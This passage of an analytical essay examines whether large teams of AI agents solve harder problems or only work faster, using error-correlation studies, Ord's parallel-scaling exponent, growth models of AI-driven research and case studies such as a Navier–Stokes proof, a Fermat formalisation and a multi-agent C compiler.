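Two fully mixed agents matched sixteen identical ones, but the figures for identical agents and for different personas are averages over three teams that each used a single model. If the best of the three models scored 75% and the others about 61%, a mixed team with 71.5% would score above the average but below the best model alone.

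The voting result for two agents also can't come from combining their opinions. If the system picks an answer at random when two agents disagree, the vote's expected accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies. Any gain with two agents must therefore come from better agents, better prompts or an informed way of breaking ties. This limit doesn't apply to the larger mixed teams or the debating ones.

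Agents can write more varied reasoning without supplying much more independent evidence. On ARC, a set of school science questions, giving agents different personas increased the variety of their written reasoning about three times as much as using different models did. But the personas raised voting accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models.

Mixing models can also bring in weaker members. In experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, combining three model families raised the ceiling on the effective number from 1.18 to 1.86 on MMLU-Hard, but the mixed team of 30 scored 44.5%, compared with 57.9% for the Qwen team. On GSM-Hard, the mixed team scored 32.0% and the Qwen team 26.4%. The comparison is rough because the mixed teams answered only 200 questions from each test.

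Careful selection can avoid this loss, but the gains are small. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two whose errors overlapped with the others' errors. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%, but raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. They also needed an answer key to choose the replacements.

### Strong models increasingly fail together

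The largest gains from mixing come from small models, and mixing strong ones will probably help less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises.

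Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested much newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent judges. When one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent.

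Part of this correlation could come from errors in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 3% of the pairs and the judges otherwise made independent errors, good judges would appear to fail together on that 3%, and this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation between weaker judges. But strong judges make so few errors that a few wrong labels matter much more.

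Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent but did not reliably make its vote more accurate. A panel of six strong judges and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a second set of pairs, which tested judgments about the safety of answers, the strong judges were much less accurate, and the mixed panel scored 71.3% to their 68.0%. Weaker judges are more likely to help where the strong ones are not much more accurate than they are.

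### Keeping agents apart

Agents working in separate contexts keep differences in their answers that discussion would remove, but the team still has to use those differences. On GSM-Hard, self-correcting agents kept many more distinct answers than debating agents did, yet their vote was less than two percentage points more accurate.

The benefit is clearer when each agent searches a different place and someone can check what it finds. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, the independent agents found nine flaws that the cooperating team had missed. Any real flaw counted, however many agents had overlooked it, whereas a private fact in the hidden-profile test counted only if most of the group was persuaded by it.

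## Do thousands of agents solve harder problems, or the same problems sooner?

The measurements so far suggest that the benefit is mainly speed: a large team tends to reach the result that one agent would have reached with more time, and it uses more tokens to do so. But speed can determine which problems get solved in practice. Hardly anyone would wait five years for one agent to solve a problem, but they might wait four days for a team to solve it.

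A team of copies has a low effective number of independent members, which limits how much voting helps. This matters less when the agents divide the work, because two agents that would vote the same way can still prove different lemmas (intermediate results in a proof) or repair different files.

### What ten times as many agents are worth

In a 2026 post called *Swarm Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how many extra tokens agents use when they work in parallel. He treats a swarm of agents as a new form of inference scaling, which means using more computation to run a model. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 475*, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they ran side by side, they could in theory finish in about half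 the time.

The parallel exponent λ extends this to other team sizes. If each of $N$ agents uses $t$ tokens, together they achieve what one agent would achieve with

$$N^{\lambda}\,t$$

tokens. If λ is 1, working in parallel loses nothing. If λ is 0, the extra agents add nothing. For the swarm of four, $4^\lambda = 2$, so λ is 0.5. Ord puts the value of ten times as many agents at three to five times the tokens of one agent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

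Going from one agent to a thousand takes three tenfold steps. If the rule holds that far, a thousand agents use a thousand times as many tokens as one agent, but do only as well as a single agent given between 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as many. The table gives the range for other team sizes, with λ rounded to 0.5 and 0.7. The last two columns compare a team with a single agent that runs until it reaches the same result.

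| Agents | Worth, in multiples of one agent's tokens | Total tokens for the same result | Time for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2–2.6 | 1.5–2 times as many | 38–50% |
| 10 | 3.2–5 | 2–3.2 times as many | 20–32% |
| 100 | 10–25 | 4–10 times as many | 4–10% |
| 1,000 | 32–126 | 8–32 times as many | 0.8–3% |
| 10,000 | 100–631 | 16–100 times as many | 0.2–1% |

For any λ between 0 and 1, a team is faster than one agent but less efficient per token. That fits the equal-budget benchmark studies, where single agents usually did at least as well as teams. Economists use a similar parameter for human research, called "stepping on toes" because people who work on the same thing at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that swarms behave much like human teams in this respect.

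OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives similar company data. The model has a setting called ultra that runs four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI plotted scores against waiting time on three tests, covering web research, attacks on software and command-line work. It compared one agent with four on all three tests, and also included 16 agents on two of them. More agents gave better scores in less time on all three, but used more tokens.

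In an interview with Patel (2026), Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, also described parallel agents as a way to avoid long waits. He considers them less efficient than one agent that has all the context, and he admitted that the field lacks good science on teams of thousands.

### How a thousandfold effort becomes a small gain

Naam thinks extra agents mostly add speed. To support this, he charts the gains measured in experiments against the gains assumed in models of runaway AI progress, scaling each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals 1. At a hundred agents, the assumed gains are already well above the measured ones, and when he extends the curves to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude.

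Part of that gap could come from what each curve measures. Benchmark scores often rise by a roughly fixed amount each time the tokens grow tenfold. Suppose one agent gains six points from each tenfold increase in its tokens. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in agents adds half as much, or three points. Going from one agent to a billion takes nine tenfold increases, so the total gain is 27 points, or nine of Naam's units. But measured in equivalent tokens, a billion agents are equivalent to one agent with about 32,000 times the tokens, a gain of more than 14,000 units.

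So Ord's fairly high λ and Naam's small gains could both be correct. A swarm can save a lot of time while adding only a few points to a score, because one agent with the same extra time would also have gained only a few points. But Naam also suggests that the gains on harder problems may stop altogether, which would mean that λ falls towards zero as teams grow.

He also summarises his earlier work on AI research at OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments rose as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, far below Ord's range. The comparison is loose because researchers spend tokens on many things besides experiments, the number of experiments also depends on the available chips, and the count ignores their quality. These figures are better evidence about bottlenecks in a company than about how well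 agents work together.

Epoch AI is more optimistic about parallel work. It expects parallel instances to save time, improve accuracy and reliability, and help models with harder tasks. When a task has a deadline, it is hard to tell whether a team can solve harder problems or is only faster. If every system has an hour, a team that does ten times as much thinking in that hour will solve some problems that one agent can't finish, and so score higher, even if one agent could have solved them all with more time.

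The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving so quickly, with or without swarms. OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison of the two sources of improvement:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 84.4% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
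| SEC-Bench Pro (attacks on complex software) | 45.8% | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The new model added 6 points on BrowseComp and 25 on SEC-Bench Pro, while the extra agents added 2 and 3. A team had little room to improve the BrowseComp score, but more than a quarter of the SEC-Bench Pro tasks remained unsolved, and the extra agents solved only about a tenth of those. Training a new model costs far more than starting three more agents, so these results don't show which is better value for money. They do suggest that the next model would help more with harder problems than a few more copies of the current one.

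### Does λ make an intelligence explosion more likely?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems then improve it faster. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made such an explosion less likely, but Clark quotes him as concluding that this "appears to not be the case".

A standard growth model shows why λ matters. Let $A$ be the quality of AI algorithms, $R$ the number of AI researchers working at once and $g$ the growth rate of $A$. Then

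$$g = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms let more of them run, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$ and $g$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. With a β of 0.4, for example, each doubling of algorithm quality would raise the growth rate by 15% if λ were 0.6 and lower it by 7% if λ were 0.3.

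A high λ is therefore not enough to settle the outcome, which also depends on β. Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He adds that AI systems doing all the research and coding would still face diminishing returns.

The model also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find, build and test each improvement, and some improvements depend on earlier ones. Trammell therefore caps the useful number of researchers at a level that depends on the tools for dividing and recombining work, and he considers three cases:

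- If those tools improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard model's prediction is unchanged.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, though more slowly.
- If they only keep pace with ordinary growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The cap may start much higher for AI researchers than for human ones. A new copy begins with everything its predecessors know and can read their experiment logs immediately, so it doesn't need years of training. But copies share their biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

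Chai's simulated research tasks show how such a cap arises. He modelled them on two real searches for better ways to train AI models. An average task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step builds on at least one step in the layer above, and the time per step rises from one unit at the top to ten at the bottom. One agent would need about 3,000 units to finish every step. The longest chain of dependent steps takes about 94 units, so no team of any size could finish more than about 33 times faster than one agent. Ord's rule with a λ of 0.7 would exceed that cap, giving a thousand agents a speed-up of 126.

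The chain matters even if you only want the best result. In the two real searches, the best recipe was 94% and 92% of the way down the chain, so a team couldn't have found it early by trying many first steps at once.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used the largest of these teams to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so.

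OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest while a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time although its energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D of the official problem. Lean has checked the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported the problem as resolved, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described it as the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

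OpenAI used an unreleased model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time. The work went through several stages:

1. On September 1, the company started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and each could exchange messages with others in its group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite.
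2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), and solved it.
3. OpenAI's staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on to the others.
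5. A group of around 10,000 agents found the solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would have cost about $6.5 million.

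If 10,000 agents wrote all 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, each wrote 13 million, or about 41 per second. A single agent would need a century to write that many tokens at the same speed. But by Ord's rule, it would need fewer tokens for the same result because it wouldn't duplicate work, so it would finish in one to six years. This estimate is rough, because the number of agents varied during the run and nobody has confirmed the rule for such large teams. Still, speed can look like greater ability, because a company can plan a four-day run but would have no reason to start a six-year one if better models arrive every few months.

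One agent might also never have found the proof, because it could have spent years trying to show that fluids stay smooth, which is false. OpenAI avoided that risk by assigning some groups to prove smoothness and others to disprove it, although the work of the first groups could at best produce useful by-products.

Patel was surprised that the agents didn't lose more efficiency by working in parallel at this scale. He estimates that 130 billion tokens correspond to about 4,000 years of one person's full-time thinking. But the token total doesn't show how much efficiency was lost. The agents could have duplicated nine tenths of their work and still have written 130 billion tokens and found the same proof.

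OpenAI's account includes no attempt at Navier–Stokes by a smaller team. The closest comparison is the Euler run, in which 100 agents worked for 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, against up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. A team of 100 agents could therefore solve a well-known open problem with this model, though OpenAI had listed that problem among the easier ones. The Navier–Stokes run also depended on the Euler run, because its 10,000 agents started from the Euler solution.

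The model itself is the other likely explanation. OpenAI began the project partly because the new model's performance had suddenly improved. GPT-6 Astra could write the finished proof in Lean, but the run contains no evidence that any number of Astra agents would have found the proof.

Lean also helped only at the end, because there was no complete proof to check during the search. Until then, the staff and Codex had to judge which partial ideas were worth sharing. The group that succeeded had received such guidance, so people did some of the selection, even though the agents produced the mathematics.

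### The dispute over credit

The dispute is about where the idea came from, not whether the proof is correct. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, at Anthropic, had been working together on related problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish, and that researchers there then used a language model to finish the proof with a single prompt.

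OpenAI confirms that its effort was prompted by a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. When OpenAI contacted them after finishing, it learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, while its own agents had solved the version without a force. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced version and says that its own proofs differ significantly from theirs.

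OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely. Axios says the larger issue is whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools for unpublished work.

The answer also affects what the run shows about using many agents. If the model had learned something of the pair's method, people supplied a key idea and the agents contributed less than it appears. Even if it hadn't, the rumour was useful because it suggested that problems of this kind were now solvable and helped persuade a company to spend millions of dollars on them.

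### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

In Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents' task was to formalise a known proof, which means writing it out in Lean. The theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalisation is an enormous task, but it divides well because agents can prove different lemmas at the same time once they agree on the exact statements.

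Anthropic has done this with two teams of very different sizes:

| | First formalisation | Second formalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Output tokens per hour | 23 million | about 70 million |

The second team was the lead and 999 helpers that Martin described. It finished in about a ninth of the time because, as the last two rows show, it wrote three times as many tokens per hour and needed only a third as many in total. Having more agents can explain the faster writing but probably not the smaller total, because adding agents normally raises the total.

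Suppose the first team had fifty agents. By Ord's rule, using a thousand agents with the same model would multiply the total tokens needed for the same result by 2.5 to 4.5. Instead, the total fell to a third, so other changes must have cut token use by a factor of roughly 7 to 13. The second team used a newer model, and the researchers supplied it with 47 lemmas. They didn't steer the agents during the run, so human correction along the way doesn't explain the saving.

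The second team was perhaps 10 to 40 times as large as the first but wrote only three times as many tokens per hour. Agents may have been waiting for Lean or for one another's lemmas, or the newer model may have written less and read more. We can't tell from these two runs how long a hundred agents using the newer model and the same lemmas would have taken.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A smaller project shows more clearly when extra agents stop helping. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. The run took about two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and used 140 million output tokens. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code, and their compiler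 could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The agents had no coordinator. Each picked a task, recorded it in a shared folder so the others wouldn't take it, and merged its work when it finished. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because every agent could take a different failure.

Running agents in parallel stopped helping when they reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they were no more useful than a single agent. In Ord's terms, λ had dropped to about zero, although the model and the number of agents had not changed.

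Carlini solved the problem by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a long-established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. Different agents could now look for different bugs in different files, so working in parallel helped again.

Test suites and GCC were used to check the compiler, and they give a weaker guarantee than a Lean proof. Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, but his contribution was large because his tests determined what the agents could work on separately. He also compared the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could compile large real projects, so the hardest part of the task again depended on a better model.

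### One mathematician and the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge produced the proof by guiding the model. He directed the approach for much of the way, until Claude overtook him near the end.

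The checking was as strict as for Navier–Stokes. The first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it within a day, as it recorded in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The human contribution differed, however. OpenAI's staff chose targets and passed ideas between groups, while Alpöge worked on the mathematics itself. Someone who can tell early that an approach is hopeless can save a team from exploring it thousands of times.

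The proof by one mathematician working with Claude is strong evidence of what current models can do with expert help. It isn't evidence about the value of large teams, because one person can direct any number of agents and the number behind this proof isn't established. Comparing it with the work of OpenAI's 10,000 agents therefore doesn't show that good guidance can replace a large number of agents.

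### Changing only the number of agents

The large runs changed several things at once. OpenAI updated its model in the middle of the Navier–Stokes work, and Anthropic's second Fermat team had a newer model and a different starting point. To learn what the extra agents contributed, researchers would have to run teams of different sizes with the same model, tools and instructions.

Trammell proposes such an experiment, in which researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as finding faster ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. They could see at what size the agents begin mainly to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools can change that size.

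A comparison over a fixed period would measure speed directly. To find out whether large teams also solve harder problems, researchers would need to let a single agent run until it matches the team or stops making progress. If it catches up, the team only saved time. If it stops short of the team's result, the team added something that more time alone couldn't supply.

The experiment would also have to account for improvements getting harder to find. Suppose ten agents make NanoGPT's training 20% faster in a day and a hundred agents make it 30% faster. The hundred may have wasted most of their effort on duplicated work, or used up the easy improvements in the first few hours and spent the rest of the day on difficult ones. Trammell's design has to separate these two explanations, because better coordination would reduce only the duplicated work.

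## What happens where no automatic check exists?

Where no program can check the results, extra attempts mostly give people and laboratories more candidates to test. Models can shorten the list, but they have done little better than chance at judging research ideas unless researchers trained them on experts' ratings. Models' work on tasks that people judge has still improved quickly, probably more because of better models than because of extra attempts.

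### Four ways to check a result

Tasks fall into four groups, by what can distinguish a good result from a bad one. The times in the table are approximate.

| What settles the matter | Examples | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker or test suite | Lean proofs, code with thorough tests | Seconds to hours |
| An experiment | A protein's predicted function, a drug's effect | Weeks to years |
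| Expert judgement | An essay, a game, a proof in ordinary prose, the promise of a research idea | Minutes to months |
| Later events | A company's strategy, a treatment's effect over decades | Years |

A task can pass through several of these groups. Experts first judge whether a research idea is worth testing, and an experiment then shows whether it is true. A doctor can assess a proposed treatment in minutes, but a clinical trial takes years, and some side effects appear only decades later. Writing stays in the expert judgement group because no experiment or later event can prove that an essay is good.

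Strategy is the hardest to check. A thousand agents could write a thousand business plans, but a company can carry out only one, and nobody can rerun the same years with a different plan.

The cost of a check determines how much a large number of attempts is worth. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, contrasts a mathematical proof, which has formal rules to check it against, with a predicted protein function, which somebody has to test in a living system. If producing one candidate costs $g$, checking it costs $c$ and a share $p$ of candidates is right, then finding one right candidate by checking them in turn costs on average

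$$\frac{g+c}{p}$$

For code with a good test suite, the cost of a check, $c$, is very small, so a cheap model that is right once in a thousand tries can still be economical. If each check is a $10,000 experiment and 1% of ideas are right, each success costs a million dollars on average, even if the ideas are free. Making ideas cheaper then saves almost nothing, while raising the share that are right to 10% cuts the cost per success to $100,000.

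### Ten thousand hypotheses

Suppose a team of agents proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and a judge passes 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The shortlist then contains 90 true hypotheses and 990 false ones. The judge has raised the share of true hypotheses from 1% to 8.3%, but finding all 90 would still take more than a thousand experiments.

Most laboratories can't run a thousand experiments. The table shows what a laboratory would find on average if it could test only 100 hypotheses, picked at random from the shortlist.

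| Hypotheses proposed | Judge | Shortlist | True ones found in 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | Passes 10% of false ones | 1,080 | 8 |
| 100,000 | Passes 10% of false ones | 10,800 | 8 |
| 10,000 | Passes 1% of false ones | 189 | 48 |
| 10,000 | Two judges, each passing 10% of false ones | 180 | 45 |

Once the shortlist is longer than the laboratory can test, generating ten times as many hypotheses makes no difference. A more accurate judge helps a lot, and so does a second judge whose mistakes are independent of the first one's.

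More hypotheses do help if the judge can rank them. Suppose it scores each one, and the scores of true and false hypotheses follow two bell curves of equal width. The curves are far enough apart that a single cut-off would pass 90% of the true hypotheses and 10% of the false ones. The laboratory could then test the hundred with the highest scores. If the agents had proposed 10,000 hypotheses, about 50 of those hundred would be true, and if they had proposed 100,000, about 95 would be. But this works only if the very highest scores are reliable, and real reward models often give some of their highest scores to wrong answers.

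*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that AI can improve the design of the next experiment even where physical experiments limit the speed of research. It can do this by comparing earlier results with the proposed hypotheses on a scale that no single researcher could match. In the best case, where exactly one of 10,000 hypotheses is true and each experiment rules out half of those that remain, 14 experiments are enough to find it.

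Few fields are that convenient. An experiment on one gene often reveals little about a hypothesis concerning another, and researchers must wait for each result before they can plan the next test. The argument does show that when experiments are scarce, extra thinking could help in choosing which ones to run.

### Two thousand agents and a mouse brain

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research reported a large team's work on a problem of this kind. The team used an atlas of the mouse brain, which Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*. To make the atlas, the scientists had switched off 1,947 disease-related genes and measured how gene activity changed in more than 7.7 million cells.

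The agents started after those experiments had finished. *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some agents analysed the cells' responses and searched the scientific literature, and that the system then combined the findings into a graph linking genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that there were 1,946 agents. They ran on GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model, and finished in 32 minutes.

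OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents its results as research leads, with possible clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. When the scientists disrupted this gene, genes that help make cholesterol became more active, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). The agents suggested that faulty cholesterol transport might contribute to the disease. At the end of October, this hypothesis was still awaiting experiments, and no laboratory had reported confirming any of the leads.

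The researchers estimate that one person would need several months to a year for the same analysis, based on assumed rather than measured reading times. If all the agents worked for the full 32 minutes, their combined time was about 1,040 hours, or roughly half a working year. That is close to the estimate for a person, so nearly all the time saved came from running the agents in parallel.

There is also some evidence that the team's reports were better than a single agent's. Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which, considering how new the explanations were, how well the evidence supported them and whether they deserved follow-up. In 60 judgements, they preferred the team's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with 5 ties.

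This is a large preference, but it doesn't show that the team's explanations are more often true. In the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 sources while the single agent cited 11, and a report with more references can look better supported without being more accurate. The obvious next test is to run the experiments each system recommends and count how many succeed.

### More ideas than experiments

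Surveys suggest that many scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

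In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists surveyed were held up mainly by physical experiments or data collection, and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven saved hours is an hour and three quarters, so checking reduces the benefit but doesn't cancel it.

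The survey is consistent with the calculation about the 10,000 hypotheses, but it can't show that AI caused the backlogs. The scientists described their own experience, and a laboratory's backlog can also grow because its funding shrinks. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, since scientists bothered to list them.

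Data on actual use support this. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. AI output therefore needs the most expert attention on the work where that attention is scarcest.

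More laboratory robots could ease the shortage of experiments, but only in some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

### Eighty agents and a bad game

Anthropic's teams of 10 to 80 agents, described earlier, built bad fantasy games under all three prompts the researchers tried: a basic instruction to work together, a list of roles, and a hierarchy under one chief executive. Slow experiments can't explain these poor results, because making a game requires no laboratory work.

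Anthropic reports that the games ran at unplayable speeds, had interfaces nobody could understand and were very hard to learn. It concludes that the models have poor taste in this area and need a lot of human direction.

The agents could have tested for some of these faults objectively. A simple program could have measured the game's speed, and an agent that hadn't seen the code could have tried to learn the rules. The agents failed partly because they didn't run such checks. It is harder to test whether a game is fun, because the agents would have needed human players or a model that could predict what people enjoy.

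Anthropic gives no scores for the games, so we can't tell whether 80 agents made a slightly better game than ten did. But the extra agents clearly didn't make up for the missing judgement.

### Can models do the judging?

If there are too few experts to read everything, a model could rate the candidates against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The largest test of this used scientists' opinions of research ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, extracted the central puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints and had 26 models propose hypotheses to solve it. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate the proposals, and 6,749 scientists did so, judging novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the ideas.

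Three models then rated ideas with the same rubric. Their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models scored most ideas somewhat above the middle of the scale, even when the researchers encouraged them to use extreme scores. Telling a model to adopt the scientist's point of view helped only a little.

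Comparing ideas in pairs didn't solve the problem. The table shows how often each judge preferred the same idea as the scientist who had rated both. The last two rows show 14-billion-parameter models that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini with web research | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Best general reward model tested | 49% | 53% | 55% |
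| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

A coin toss would score 50%. On software repairs, though, the pairwise judging that Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested recovered about 78% of the gain a perfect judge would have given. A judge of repairs can look for an error in the code, but a judge of research ideas has to predict what an experiment would find or what a scientist would value.

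People often disagree about such judgments too. Bao and colleagues looked at 26,731 conference submissions and found that when one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer shared that preference 61% of the time. The trained models scored higher than that, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers judged finished papers instead of short hypotheses and hadn't been trained to predict one another's ratings.

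The table uses bell curves like those in the hypothesis example to show how much a judge of this quality would help. It assumes that 1% of hypotheses are true and that the laboratory tests the hundred with the highest scores.

| Judge prefers a true hypothesis to a false one | True among the top 100 of 10,000 | True among the top 100 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| 67% of the time | 4 | 6 or 7 |
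| 96.5% of the time | 50 | 95 |

The last row shows the 67% judge from the earlier example. With this judge, the laboratory finds about four times as many true hypotheses as it would by picking at random, but generating ten times as many proposals adds only two or three more true ones.

Even this may be too generous, because the 67% measures agreement with scientists' opinions, not with experimental results. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings will tend to learn that preference. However, the judges that scored near chance were models from 2025, and current ones may do better.

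### Translating claims into formal language

Another option is to turn work that only an expert can judge into work that a computer can check. In mathematics, this means translating a proof into Lean. However, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that translating research proofs still takes substantial resources. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

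Pseudo-formalisation is a compromise that takes less work than full formalisation. It divides a written proof into self-contained blocks, and a language model checks each block. Nie and colleagues tested it on Hard2Verify, a set of solutions that experts had marked step by step. The method caught 89.6% of the faulty solutions when it was allowed to reject up to 5% of the valid ones. It caught none when it wasn't allowed to reject any valid solution, presumably because it rated at least one valid solution as poorly as the worst faulty ones.

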